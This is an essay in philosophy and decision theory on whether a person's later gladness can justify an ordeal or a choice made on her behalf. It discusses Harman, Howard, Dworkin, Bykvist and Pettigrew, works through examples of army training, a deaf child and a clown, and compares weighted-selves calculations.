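If the blind-choice result holds, it shows that predicting a person's later preference is different from discovering one she already has. An experimenter who knew which key a participant had pressed could predict, somewhat better than chance, that she would come to prefer Greece to Thailand. But the key press produced that preference, so the experimenter could not have discovered it in her beforehand. Similarly, someone could correctly predict that Joan's cousin would be pleased with the training even if he had no preference for it beforehand.

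### Built or discovered

Paul Slovic and other psychologists conclude from findings like these that people often build a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever the situation brings to mind. The economist Charles Plott holds that people have underlying tastes and discover them through experience, so their early answers are erratic and later ones settle down. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take a middle position. A parent buying a first pushchair may not know whether to prefer a heavy one, which seems stable, or a light one, which is easier to steer. After a year with a heavy one, the parent is certain that light is better. Hoeffler and Ariely had 84 students practise with unpleasant noises that varied in loudness, length and reward. Preferences settled fastest among students whose practice choices involved real trade-offs.

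A person's answers would become steadier with experience whether she was discovering a taste or forming one, so steadier answers do not favour either theory. A better test is whether an arbitrary starting point stops affecting people's answers as they gain experience, as it should if they are discovering their tastes. Ariely and his co-authors had some evidence against discovery from their 2003 work. People who had heard a sample of an annoying noise, and who then sat through it for pay, still demanded more or less money depending on an arbitrary number they had considered first. But that was one short session. In the poetry and holiday experiments, everyone answered before attending the full reading or taking the trip, so they had not yet had the experience that Plott thinks would reveal a taste.

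In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden question an assumption that discovery shares with much of behavioural economics. Economists often treat inconsistent answers as errors that hide consistent preferences, which they try to recover by removing the errors. This approach assumes that each person has an inner rational chooser whose wishes are distorted before they are expressed. Infante and his co-authors object that psychology gives no reason to believe in this chooser. Someone with perfect attention, memory and logic might still want cake more when it is at the front of a display, without making any mistake in reasoning.

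Some inconsistencies are clearly mistakes. In the lottery experiment, 132 of 718 people chose, at least once, a lottery that was worse whatever their attitude to risk. Anyone who wants more money rather than less can recognise that as an error by the standard of her own aim. The poetry students had no such standard. A student who knows that the question affected her can disregard the question, but she still cannot tell which of her two possible answers would have been undistorted. The objection is therefore most convincing when people have no prior aim that favours one answer, which is when indeterminacy is most plausible anyway.

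### From small choices to ordeals

None of these people faced a hardship worse than an annoying noise. Many of the choices were hypothetical, and the lottery players could win a few pounds. The experiments do not test whether the results apply to a year in the barracks.

Ariely and his co-authors deliberately picked an ambiguous experience, and they accept that some experiences are plainly good or bad. But they argue that decisions about marriage, education and jobs are even more open to arbitrary influence, because each involves a long mixture of different experiences that is hard to add up. A year of training would mix cold mornings and humiliation with friendship and perhaps pride, and most people who consider it have never done anything similar.

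People also think longer about a year of their lives than about a free poetry reading, and they may have firm feelings about pain or about leaving home. Joan would probably refuse however the brochure was worded, but her cousin's answer depends on the wording. The experiments make it more believable that people like him exist, though they don't show how many there are.

The results on choice are harder to extend, because nobody in the holiday studies took the holidays they chose. Sharot and her co-authors claim only that the change lasts until people act on the decision, and they cite an earlier study in which experiencing the chosen option reduced its inflated value. A small boost from having chosen the training might not last through the first week. If Joan's family chose for her, she might not get even that boost, since ratings did not change when a computer chose.

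In the experiments closest to an ordeal, from 1959 and 1966, people who went through a severe initiation to join a group liked the group more than people who had a mild one. Chen and Risen, who discuss these experiments, explain that this is evidence of a changed attitude only because everyone agreed to go through with the initiation. If a quarter of those facing the severe initiation had refused, the rest would have been keener on the group from the start. People drop out of real training programmes, so the approval of those who finish partly reflects who was willing to stay.

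## The army, the deaf child and the clown: why later gladness does not settle the choice

Suppose researchers solved the problem of dropouts and found that nearly everyone who goes through army training, even unwillingly, is glad of it afterwards. Someone deciding whether to enlist would still need to know how much that gladness should count. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, considers a possible recruit who resembles Joan but is free to choose. It is peacetime, so joining the Army Reserves carries little risk of combat. The recruit does not mind what other people call her laziness and wimpiness, and she likes her habit of challenging authority. The army would make her tough, self-assured and respectful of authority, and she would come to value these changes. She reasons that if she joins she will be glad she did, so she should join.

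People often reason this way, and are often right to. Harman describes having to choose one evening between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that if she worked she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. *Later gladness* here means preferring, afterwards, what happened to what would otherwise have happened, rather than feeling happy. Harman thinks the reasoning about the paper is good and the reasoning about the army is bad, although both have the same form.

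The recruit would understand accurately what the army had done to her, and it is reasonable for people to like who they have become, so delusion does not explain the difference. Her gladness would be unlike that of someone whose perceptions a drug had warped so badly that she made terrible choices and was delighted with them. It would also be unlike that of an explorer who came home pleased because misleading evidence had convinced her that she had discovered something. Nobody should take the drug or go exploring for the sake of gladness like that.

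### Reflection for Desires

Harman suggests that the recruit's reasoning depends on a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*. Under this principle, a person should prefer an outcome now if she reasonably believes that she will reasonably prefer it in the future, and that she will not then be in a worse position than she is now to know the facts or judge what is valuable.

If the recruit has made up her mind to join, she can predict that she will reasonably prefer having joined. She has no reason to think the army will leave her worse informed or a worse judge of value. By the principle, she should already prefer joining, and so her decision is correct. (The principle can only support a decision she has already made, because until then she cannot predict that she will have the preference.)

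The principle is attractive because a parallel one for beliefs looks sound. Suppose someone reasonably believes that she will later reasonably have a certain degree of confidence in a claim, and that she will not then be in a worse position to know whether it is true. According to *Reflection for Beliefs*, she should have that degree of confidence now. For example, suppose a friend has seen a woman's X-ray and tells her only that, once she has looked at it properly, she will be 90% confident that her wrist is broken. She should be about 90% confident already, because her later self will be better informed about the same question she is asking now.

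Harman argues that the parallel fails. Beliefs always aim at the truth, and whether the woman's wrist is broken will not change before she sees the X-ray. Preferences have no such fixed aim. What it is reasonable for someone to prefer depends partly on whom she loves and what sort of person she is, and both can change without her learning anything new.

A defender of the principle could reply that preferences have a fixed aim, which is whatever would be best. If so, anyone who knows that one outcome is better than another in every way she should care about ought always to prefer it. Harman uses examples of parents to argue that such a person need not always prefer the better outcome.

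### The deaf child and the teenage mother

In one example, a couple's baby, Stevie, is deaf. They can have him fitted with a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the auditory nerve and would let him understand speech. They have deaf friends whose interests, friendships and characters owe a great deal to being deaf, and who do not wish they had been cured as babies. The couple realise that if they refuse the implant, Stevie will probably grow into a happy deaf man, and that they will love him as he is and not wish he had become someone very different. They conclude that they should refuse.

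Harman thinks the parents should choose the implant, because she believes it is worse to be deaf than to hear. But she does not think their later gladness would be a mistake. They could admit that Stevie's life would have gone better with the implant and still reasonably prefer the son they have. Their reason for this preference is their love for a particular man, shaped by twenty years of being deaf. When they have to decide, Stevie is a baby whom deafness has not yet shaped. They can foresee the love, but they do not have it yet, so it cannot justify their choice.

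Harman's other example is a fourteen-year-old girl who is deciding whether to conceive a child. If she does, she will love the child and be glad that he exists. She will probably also get less education and find it harder to be a good mother. If she waits until her twenties, she will have a different child. As an adult, she may recognise that waiting would have been much better for her and still prefer that her son exists. This later preference does not make it reasonable for her to conceive at fourteen.

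Each example is meant as a counterexample to Reflection for Desires, because the person can foresee a reasonable preference that she should not have yet. But only Stevie's case counts against the idea that people should always prefer what is better. Waiting would not have been better for the teenager's son, who would never have existed, so the actual outcome is better in one respect. If Harman is right about deafness, refusing the implant is worse for Stevie, for his parents and overall, yet they can still reasonably be glad of it.

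Setiya (2014), in *The Ethics of Existence*, imagines a doctor warning a patient that any child she conceives in the next two months will have a serious, incurable disability, but one that people live with happily. According to the summary in PhilArchive's *Citations of "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning*, Setiya argues that parents should often be glad in retrospect of an inadvisable conception because of the moral importance of the child's existence, rather than their attachment to the child. This could explain the teenage mother's change of preference without appealing to love, but it could not explain the recruit's, since the recruit exists whether or not she joins.

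### From loved ones to ordeals

The recruit does not gain anyone new to love, so Harman needs another explanation for her case. Harman argues that what people can reasonably prefer also changes with their character and history. It can be unreasonable to want a terrible, life-changing experience later this year, even if it would bring valuable lessons and character traits. But after going through it, the same person can reasonably prefer that it happened.

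The philosopher Philip Pettit objected that the examples of parents show only that Reflection for Desires fails when love is involved. Harman replies that once we know the general principle is false, there is no reason to believe a version restricted to other cases. But experience sometimes teaches people what is valuable, and that is a reason to believe a restricted version. If Callard's music student comes to hear what is good in the music, her later opinion of the class should carry more weight than her present one.

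As with the student, it may be hard to tell whether the recruit would learn that toughness is worth having or merely get used to being tough. Her gladness would be evidence for joining only if she had learned something. But she would be equally glad in both cases, so a survey of happy veterans would not show which of the two to expect.

Golub, in *Personal Value, Biographical Identity, and Retrospective Attitudes*, gives a fuller account of why people are glad of a past that was not the best available. He believes that his life would have been better if his parents had moved from Romania to France when he was a child, but he does not regret that they stayed. This is partly because he is attached to his spouse, friends and work in philosophy, none of which he would probably have had in France. But people can also be glad of lives that included poverty and hardship, even when they see nothing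 good in the hardship itself. Golub thinks this is because certain events become part of a person's *biographical identity*, the history that makes her who she is in her own eyes.

This fits ordeals well. A veteran may be glad of her year in the barracks because she thinks of it as part of who she is, without thinking it was a good year. Someone who has not yet served cannot be attached to the year in this way, because her future is still open. Golub concludes that people making decisions should aim for what is best rather than for a life they will reasonably be glad of.

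Neither account implies that gladness is inevitable. Golub mentions a man who committed a murder in his youth and regrets it all the more because it has come to define him. Harman points out that a mother can love her daughter and still wish she had been spared a terrible ordeal, even one that partly formed her character.

People also look back on an ordeal when the pain is over. Harman discusses an example from Derek Parfit in which a patient wakes on Sunday and cannot remember whether she had a very painful operation on Saturday or is about to have a less painful one. Most people would hope that they had already had the more painful operation, although on Thursday they would have chosen the less painful one. Harman thinks that both preferences are reasonable. Similarly, a veteran may remember her cold mornings accurately and still give them less weight because they are over, whereas Joan's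 would all be still to come.

Memory can mislead people as well. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, quotes Peter Gardner's complaint that nostalgia removes the unpleasant parts of the past. Chwang replies that people also see the future too favourably, so nostalgia is a reason to distrust badly informed opinions whenever they are held. This answers the worry about nostalgia well, but it does not affect Parfit's example, in which the patient knows exactly how painful each operation is.

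### Glad either way

There seems to be a simpler objection to the teenager's reasoning. If she waits, she will have a different child, whom Harman calls Tommy, and she will be glad that she waited. Her choice is *self-reinforcing*, meaning that she will later prefer whichever option she takes. The same reasoning would therefore show both that she should conceive now and that she should not, so something must be wrong with it.

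Harman agrees that this exposes a mistake, but she thinks there is another. The teenager could conclude, more modestly, that conceiving now and waiting would both be reasonable. These claims are consistent, and people do say of such choices that you can't go wrong. But conceiving at fourteen would still be unreasonable, and an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see why. So even if she expects to be glad of a choice, it doesn't follow that the choice is acceptable.

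Asking which option would leave a person more glad does not settle what she should choose. Harman imagines Mary, who is just managing to look after four children and a career. A fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary had the child, she would find the thought of life without him unbearable, whereas if she did not, she would be only mildly glad of her prudence. She should not have the child, even though she would be more intensely glad if she did.

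Harman still thinks that later gladness can be evidence about what to do. Someone choosing between working on her paper and going to a film should work because working would be better, and she would be glad of it for the same reason. Later gladness stops being good evidence when someone can see that it would have another source. Harman's examples of such sources include bad evidence, love for a particular person, and being unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have been. The recruit should suspect the last of these, because once she is tough, she may find it hard to imagine preferring the lazier woman who stayed at home.

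Being glad of a decision is also different from thinking that it was right. According to the London Review of Books' review of R. Jay Wallace's *The View from Here*, Wallace holds that people who love someone, or whose projects give their lives meaning, are committed to being glad of whatever made that person or those projects possible. This gladness has no bearing on whether the original decision was justified. To *endorse* a decision is to judge that it was justified, and a veteran can be glad of her time in the army without endorsing her reasons for enlisting.

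### Deciding for someone else

Joan's family would be telling her that she will be glad they sent her, not reasoning about their own gladness. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) argues that "you'll be glad I did it" answers a different question from the recruit's. The recruit wants to know what she should do, all things considered. A parent who says it to a child is trying to show that the child has no good complaint about how the parent treated her. A father might be entitled to say it about piano lessons even if another hobby would have been slightly better for his daughter.

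The idea has a well-known source in Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, which describes a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later recognise that they were wise. Dworkin calls this *future-oriented consent*, which depends on what the child will come to welcome rather than on what he welcomes now. For Dworkin, parents may restrict their children because children lack some of the abilities needed for fully rational decisions, and future-oriented consent limits that power. It rules out restrictions that the child will never welcome, but it does not follow that parents may do anything he will welcome.

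Howard interprets Dworkin as making the stronger claim that a decision is justified if the parent can reasonably expect the child to accept it one day. She thinks this claim has advantages. Parents who follow it have to consider what their child will care about, which is useful when people disagree about what is good for children. They can also rely on other people's reports, so hearing parents can learn a good deal from deaf adults.

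Parents might predict that their child will be glad of the result of their decision, or that the child will endorse the decision itself. Howard imagines a father who gambles his son's small college fund on slot machines and wins four times as much. The son may be happy to have the money and still think his father should not have risked it. Howard therefore asks whether the child will endorse the decision, which is a stricter test than gladness.

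Chwang separates gladness from consent in a similar way. In his example, a gang knocks a man out, so he misses a plane that explodes and kills everyone on board. He is very glad he missed it, but he can still say that the gang wronged him and demand compensation. For Chwang, consenting after the fact means not minding what someone did, in the sense of giving up any claim against them. People can also consent in this way without being glad. Chwang did not mind when a graduate student cited his unpublished draft before asking permission, although he had no wish for the student to cite it.

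Even a patient's full endorsement of a treatment may not justify it if the treatment produced the endorsement. According to Howard, John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist who could use a treatment such as shock therapy to replace a patient's philosophical beliefs. Afterwards the patient would sincerely accept both her new beliefs and the treatment. Rawls thought that her acceptance did nothing to justify the treatment. The psychiatrist would defend it by saying that the patient would be glad of it, but he could explain her gladness only by saying that he had treated her.

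Howard thinks Rawls dismisses later endorsement too quickly. All values have causes, and parents are always influencing what their children will care about. If the patient's new values developed over time, and she can defend them without mentioning the treatment, then her endorsement should count for something. Chwang also thinks that how an attitude forms matters. Brainwashing produces agreement by bypassing a person's reasoning, which an ordinary upbringing mostly doesn't do. He admits he cannot say exactly where the line between them falls.

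A year of harsh training would be hard to classify, because little sleep and constant correction might wear down Joan's judgement, while friendship and real achievements might give her reasons she could explain to anyone. Unlike the children in these examples, Joan is an adult and has refused. Chwang suggests that someone's opinion before brainwashing counts for more than the opinion it produces. So if the training worked by wearing Joan down, her earlier refusal should decide the matter.

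### The clown with broken legs

Howard's main example comes from a supposedly true story that A. J. Liebling published in 1962. An old man from the Fratellini family of clowns went on television in Paris to explain why there were so few good young clowns. He said that when he was a child, his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. He added that people nowadays would disapprove of that.

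The father could have predicted this gratitude, especially if his own father had done the same to him and he was glad of it. If predicted gladness were enough, he would have been justified, but almost everyone will agree that he was not. Some of the horror comes from the violence, so Howard suggests imagining that a surgeon altered the boy's legs instead. The father's reasoning would still look wrong.

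Howard thinks he went wrong by considering only one future. She proposes a different rule for decisions made on behalf of another person. Such a decision is justified if we can reasonably predict both that the other person will reasonably be glad of it and that he would reasonably have regretted the alternative. The rule works for Harman's paper, since Harman would be glad to have worked on it and sorry to have gone to the film.

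Harman considered a similar principle in 2009 and left it open. None of her examples counts against it, because in all of them the person would be glad either way. But she thought there might be reasonable aversions that make people regret a better outcome, just as love can make it reasonable to be glad of a worse one. She could not find a convincing example. She thought that even a parent who was tortured to save their own child could not reasonably regret it.

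The rule does not settle the clown case. If his father had left his legs alone, the son would presumably have been glad of that too, so he would have regretted neither decision. Howard recognises this and broadens the comparison to include how far the father could trust each prediction. She uses Jon Elster's idea of an *adaptive preference*, which someone unconsciously forms to fit the few options he has left. The father intends to narrow his son's options, because a boy who can only walk comically has little choice but to become a clown. He therefore cannot tell whether his son will really value clowning or just make the best of it. He has no such reason to doubt the gladness of a son with healthy legs, so only that prediction can support a decision.

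This gives the right answer, but the answer depends almost entirely on the suspicion about adaptive preferences. Without it, the father would be comparing one glad son with another. The suspicion also needs limits, because any demanding upbringing closes off some options. A child who trains as a dancer from age six misses a lot of other things, but few people would dismiss her love of dancing for that reason. The clown's case is so clear largely because the loss is severe and permanent, and the father could have seen this without predicting his son's attitudes.

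The old clown may also be right to be glad. According to PhilArchive's summary, Rosa Terlazzo (2017) argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from one point in his life and good from another, because a transformative experience can change what is good for him. If so, the clown's life can suit him even though his father had no right to impose it.

### The implant

Howard applies the comparison to Stevie and finds that it does not settle his parents' choice. Whether they accept or refuse the implant, he will probably be glad they did. She thinks his gladness would be reasonable either way, so his parents have to decide on other grounds. Howard denies that this means they cannot go wrong. There may still be a right answer, even though Stevie's later attitudes will not show which it is.

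The comparison can also fail because a person would regret every option. Howard's example is Milo, the boy in *The Phantom Tollbooth*, who longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. His choice is *self-frustrating*, meaning that whichever option he takes, he will later prefer the other. His parents may have good reasons to send him to school, but his later gladness cannot be one of them.

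Joan's family would probably be in the same position as Stevie's parents. If they send her, she will be glad she went, and if they let her stay, she may well be glad of the comfortable year and the friends she made at home. If they could show that she would regret staying, Howard's rule, as worded, would support sending her. But Howard focuses on parents of young children to set aside the question of who has the authority to decide. Joan is twenty, and her family would first have to explain why the decision was theirs.

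Dworkin would not help them much. He warns against treating adults like children whose "real" wishes someone else knows better. He thinks restrictions on adults need a different kind of justification, such as an agreement that fully rational people would make in advance to protect themselves. Such people would be most likely to accept restrictions that preserve a person's ability to make and carry out her own decisions. A waiting period before an irreversible choice might qualify, but it is hard to see how a compulsory year of harsh training could.

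### Whether it is worse to be deaf

Harman and Howard disagree about what Stevie's parents should do because they disagree about deafness. Harman argues that being deaf closes off important possibilities, and that deaf culture, though valuable, does not make up for the loss. She accepts that prejudice causes some of the burdens of being deaf, but thinks that most either cannot be removed or exist because society pays too little attention to what deaf people need.

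Howard replies that losing some possibilities does not show that the remaining ones are worse. She adds that many members of the Deaf community would reject Harman's comparison, and that many also object to calling the implant a cure, because it only approximates hearing. How much hardship deafness brings also depends on where a person lives. Howard cites Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, as a society where deafness was not a disability from the seventeenth century to the early twentieth.

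Part of the dispute is about facts. Implants are generally thought to work best before the age of three, so parents cannot wait for the child's opinion. Doctors often measure success by how well a child speaks, while Deaf advocates look at how well she acquires language of any kind. They worry that a child with an implant may lose access to sign language, which could harm her language and emotional development. Bioethics Today's *The Impossibility of Regret* reasonably points out that it is less clear what parents should do in cases of disability than in the case of the young mother.

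Several conclusions about later gladness do not depend on who is right. If Reflection for Desires were true, parents who had decided against the implant would be required to prefer that decision. To reject the principle, Harman only needs to show that they are not required to prefer it, which would be true even if the two lives were equally good. The case of the teenage mother is a counterexample to the principle whoever is right.

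The dispute also doesn't affect Harman's reply to a common argument against giving babies implants. Some deaf adults are glad that their parents did not have them cured. They conclude that everyone should have preferred this for them when they were babies, and should prefer the same for deaf babies now. Harman accepts that their gladness is reasonable, but she objects to inferring what it was reasonable to prefer about a baby from what it is reasonable to prefer about a deaf adult. Howard points out that an adult with an implant could make the same mistake in the other direction.

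Other conclusions do depend on the dispute. Harman needs deafness to be considerably worse than hearing in order to show that people can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they should care about. Howard's argument works only if people can reasonably deny that deafness greatly narrows Stevie's options. Otherwise his gladness at being deaf would be as suspect as the clown's, and her comparison would favour the implant. Howard says she wants to avoid judging which life is better, and she mostly does, but her distinction between Stevie and the clown relies on a judgement nearly as controversial.

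Joan at least prefers staying home to going. Stevie is a baby who has never compared a deaf life with a hearing one, so whoever is right about deafness, he has no preference for his parents to discover or for his later wishes to contradict. They can predict that he will be glad of the implant if he gets it and glad to be without it if he doesn't. Both predictions may be correct, but each describes a preference he would form by living the life they chose.

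That leaves open whether his parents have good reasons of their own. Peter Baumann (2018), as summarised on PhilArchive, suggests that when a big decision changes the standards by which a person will judge her life, the options may not be comparable and she may have no reason to choose either. This seems too strong for Stevie's parents, who can still ask how well implants work, whether their son will have people to sign with, and what each choice would allow him to change later.

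## The marriage dilemma: when the standard depends on the life chosen

Stevie would probably be glad of his life with or without the implant. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, asks whether one life can still be better than the other in such cases. He assumes that how good a life is for someone depends at least partly on her attitudes to it. But her attitudes may depend on which life she leads.

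In one of Bykvist's examples, a philosopher has to choose between teaching at Oxford and living in Sweden as a professional folk fiddler. Her choice is self-reinforcing, like the army recruit's, because she will come to prefer whichever life she chooses. In another example, a single woman is thinking of marrying, and her choice is self-frustrating, like Milo's. If she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, decide that her own falls short, and prefer being single. If she stays single, she will have less exacting standards and prefer being married.

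### Lives and standpoints

Bykvist puts the person's attitudes in a table. Each row gives the standpoint she would have if she led a certain life, and each column gives a life she might judge from it. A positive number means that she favours the life, for instance by being glad of it or seeing it in a good light. A negative number means that she disfavours it, and zero means that she is indifferent. With the numbers he uses for a dilemma of this kind, the table looks like this:

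| | Her attitude to married life | Her attitude to single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

In each row, the number for the life she does not lead is higher, so she will prefer the other life whichever she chooses. But the table also shows how much she would like the life she leads. She would dislike married life but like single life, even though she would then like the thought of marriage more. Bykvist thinks we should compare her attitude to each life while she is living it. Those attitudes are −2 for marriage and 6 for single life, so the single life is better for her.

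These two numbers lie on the table's diagonal, so Bykvist's view that only they count is called *diagonalism*. Diagonalism can also settle the career choice. If the philosopher would be indifferent to her life at Oxford but would favour her life as a fiddler, then fiddling is better for her, even though she would be glad of either choice.

In the marriage case, diagonalism has the odd result that the woman does best by staying single and wishing she had married. Bykvist (2010), in *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?*, accepts that a life can be better for someone even if she would not rank it higher while leading it. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, makes this easier to believe with an example. A laboratory cafeteria offers two menus, each with a pill that changes the diner's tastes. The first serves lemon sorbet, with a pill that makes her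 love sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more. The second serves the ice cream, with a pill that makes her hate both desserts, but the ice cream slightly less. Only the sorbet menu would leave her wanting the other dessert, but it is obviously the better choice, because she would be eating something she loved.

### Bykvist's reasons

If someone would prefer one life to another whichever of them she led, it seems hard to deny that the preferred life is better for her. Diagonalism conflicts with this principle. Bykvist argues that the principle is inconsistent with another plausible one, that a life is good for someone if and only if she would favour it while leading it.

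Suppose a woman would prefer city life to village life wherever she lived. In the city, she would be indifferent to her life there (0) and dislike the idea of village life (−2). In the village, where everything pleases her more, she would favour both city life (8) and village life (6). Her village life would then be good for her and her city life would not, so city life cannot be better for her. But she would prefer city life wherever she lived, so by the principle about preferences it is better for her.

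Bykvist gives up the principle about preferences. He imagines someone who would detest two lives equally if she led one of them (−20 for each) and love them equally if she led the other (+20 for each). She would not prefer either life in either case, but it would be absurd to call them equally good for her. The principle can also produce a cycle. Suppose a woman would rank three lives, from best to worst, as C, A, B if she led A; as A, B, C if she led B; and as B, C, A if she led C. She would prefer A to B whether she led A or B, so the principle implies that A is better than B. By the same reasoning, B is better than C and C is better than A, even though each of her rankings is consistent.

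Bykvist thinks the disagreement would vanish in some cases if the woman knew, in each life, exactly how her attitudes would have changed in the other. Many people want to be married only if they would still want it once married, so someone who learned that she would not might lose interest. But people can hold an ideal without this condition. A person can want to be honest even in a future where she has become dishonest and no longer minds.

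This distinction is useful for Joan's case. If she refuses only because she likes her comfort, a full account of how the year would change her might weaken her refusal, since there is less point in protecting comfort she would stop caring about. If she also thinks toughness is a bad trait, the same account could make her refuse more firmly.

Another option is to judge by the attitudes the person will actually have. The better life for the philosopher is then whichever one she goes on to live, in Oxford or in Sweden. Bykvist objects that she could not use this standard to decide, because she would first have to know where she would go, and if she already believed she would go to Oxford, she would have nothing left to decide.

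Pettigrew takes those two terms from Hare and Hedden (2015), whose *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* discusses a related problem. On some theories, what someone ought to do in light of her beliefs can depend on what she believes she will do, even if her preferences stay the same. For example, a fugitive must hide in one of two towns and thinks that her pursuer is good at predicting where she will go. Whenever she settles on one town, she has a reason to switch to the other, although all along she wants only to escape. The woman in the marriage dilemma, by contrast, knows what each choice would lead to, and her problem is that she would come to want something else.

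Bykvist also refuses to add up a person's attitudes to a life from every standpoint. If he did, each life would get −20 + 20 = 0 for the person who would either detest both lives or love both, and the two lives would again come out equal. He doesn't subtract anything for regret either. Suppose a woman favours her life (20) but would much prefer some blissful life she has imagined (100). If we subtracted 80 for regret, a life she strongly favours would count as bad. Bykvist answers that if regret really spoils her life, it will already have lowered her opinion of that life as a whole.

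These arguments seem right for the people Bykvist describes, whose attitudes stay the same throughout each life. He assumes this to keep the problem simple. He also assumes that the attitudes are rational and autonomous, which would exclude contentment produced by brainwashing. But people who marry do not change all at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that love can transform people gradually, and a wife might keep her relaxed standards for ten years before adopting the strict ones. Bykvist says his solution does not cover conflicts between attitudes held at different times. Joan would face such a conflict if her family sent her away.

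### Moreno's objection

In a later paper, Bykvist extended diagonalism to periods within a single life, so that how good a period is for someone depends only on her attitude to it at the time. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues against this version, starting with an example from Thomas Nagel. A person has an adventurous youth and a quiet old age. When young, she values the adventurous period at 10 and the quiet one at −5. When old, she values the adventurous period at −3 and the quiet one at 7. Under diagonalism, her youth scores 10 and her old age scores 7, and her dislike of each period during the other doesn't count.

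Moreno thinks that "How good was that period?" can mean two things. It can mean how well off the person was at the time, which depends on all the attitudes she held then, including those about other periods. Her youth then scores 10 − 5 = 5 and her old age −3 + 7 = 4. It can also mean how good the period was for her, given every attitude she ever has to it. Her youth then scores 10 − 3 = 7 and her old age −5 + 7 = 2. Both methods give a lifetime total of 9, and diagonalism answers neither question.

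Bykvist has a counterexample to each method. His counterexample to adding up all the attitudes to a period is someone who, when young, values her youth at −2 and her old age at −4 and, when old, values them at 2 and 4. Each period totals 0, but her life has surely improved. Moreno replies that the periods are equally good for her but that she is better off when old, because the attitudes she holds when old add up to 6, while those she held when young add up to −6.

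Moreno also tries to explain why diagonalism seems right. Suppose a young man loves grapes and knows that he will dislike them in old age. He probably wants grapes now and doesn't care whether he will have them then. Nothing that happens in his old age can disappoint his present taste, so it is reasonable to ignore that taste when asking how good his old age will be. But people sometimes mind what will happen to them later. If a young woman hates the fact that she will one day own a certain ring, Moreno sees no reason to ignore this when asking how well off she is now.

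The objection does not easily apply to the marriage dilemma, because a married woman's liking for single life is about a life she is not leading. It applies much better to ordeals, because the year Joan objects to will really happen if her family sends her away. A defender of diagonalism might answer that Joan is not worse off today because of something she will be glad of in two years. According to Moreno, Bykvist allows that attitudes to other periods may count towards the value of a whole life, though not towards the value of any one period. That would give Joan's refusal some weight, but it leaves open how much.

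### Averaging the selves

Pettigrew's weighted sum gives the earlier self's attitudes a definite weight. He came to the problem through struggling for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. In his Open for Debate piece *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he describes a person as a collective of selves with different values. The current self decides on behalf of the collective until another self takes over. Because the decision will affect later selves, the current self has something like a moral duty to take their values into account.

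The current self uses her own beliefs about what will happen. For each option, she then takes a weighted average of the *utilities* of only those selves who would live through it. Utilities are numbers that represent how strongly a self values each outcome. Suppose these are Joan's:

| Standpoint | Enduring the year | Being spared |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 40 |
| After enduring | 70 | 30 |
| After being spared | 10 | 60 |

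If Joan goes, she lives through it as her self before the year and her self after enduring it, so the score for going combines 20 and 70. The score for staying home combines 40 and 60. The 30 and the 10 are left out because each is a self's attitude to a life she did not lead.

Like Bykvist, Pettigrew ignores how people would rank a life they didn't have. He therefore rejects all reasoning of the form "I'll be glad I did it", including both the everyday cases Harman accepts and the principle she attacks. Joan would be glad of the year because 70 is more than 30. Pettigrew considers that comparison irrelevant, and for her later selves he compares 70 with 60 instead.

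With a weight of 0.3 on the earlier self and 0.7 on the later one, the scores are:

- enduring: 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 70 = 6 + 49 = 55
- being spared: 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 12 + 42 = 54

Going wins narrowly. With a weight of 0.4 on the earlier self, enduring scores 8 + 42 = 50 and being spared scores 16 + 36 = 52, so staying wins. To find where the verdict turns, let *w* be the earlier self's weight. The scores are equal when

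20*w* + 70(1 − *w*) = 40*w* + 60(1 − *w*),

which simplifies to 70 − 50*w* = 60 − 20*w*, so *w* = 1/3. Joan should go if her present self gets less than a third of the weight and stay if it gets more. If the earlier self gets no weight, the comparison is between 70 and 60, as in diagonalism. If it gets all the weight, the comparison is between 20 and 40, and only present preferences count.

Pettigrew uses an average because he thinks a collective's values should be no further from its members' values than necessary. If Joan's selves value enduring the year at 20 and 70, a score of 80 would be further from both than a score of 70. The same reasoning rules out any score outside the range 20 to 70 for enduring the year, and any score outside 40 to 60 for being spared. This is sensible, but the two ranges overlap, so it does not determine which option should score higher.

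### What could fix the weights

Pettigrew finds few rational limits on the weights, and he argues that nobody has to give their past, present and future selves equal weight. Suppose someone in an oppressive society can either campaign to change it or train herself to like it. Her past and present selves value the society at 2, and with training her future self would value it at 18. Campaigning could bring about a somewhat better society, which all three selves would value at 6. With equal weights, training scores (2 + 2 + 18)/3, or about 7.3, and campaigning scores 6, so equal weights favor learning to like the oppression, a kind of result Pettigrew finds intolerable.

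He uses the same numbers in a milder case. Aneri must choose between joining the police and working as a conservation officer. She does not value conformity much, but she would come to value it as a police officer. She should join the police only if her future self as a police officer gets a weight above (6 − 2)/(18 − 2) = 1/4.

Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who are more closely connected to the present one, rather than weighting them all equally. They might share Joan's memories, have made sacrifices that benefit her, or have values close to hers. Closeness of values can be measured as a distance. Before the year, Joan values enduring at 20 and being spared at 40. After enduring, she would value them at 70 and 30, a distance of √(50² + 10²), or about 51. After being spared, she would value them at 10 and 60, a distance of √(10² + 20²), or about 22. The self who had endured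 would be more than twice as far from her present self, so Joan could reasonably give that self less weight. If she used 0.6 for the self who had endured and 0.7 for the self who had been spared, enduring would score 50 and being spared 54.

This would protect Joan to some extent, because the more the training changed her values, the less her later approval would count. Pettigrew thinks this is an advantage. In one of his examples, Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows he will prefer to keep the money for his children when he retires. If his future self cared far more about keeping it, Fernando would not have to give way, because that self's values would also be less like his own and so get less weight.

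But the rule takes no account of why values change. Callard's music student might learn more from an excellent class than from a poor one, and so end up further from her present tastes. The rule would then give her later opinion less weight because she had learned more.

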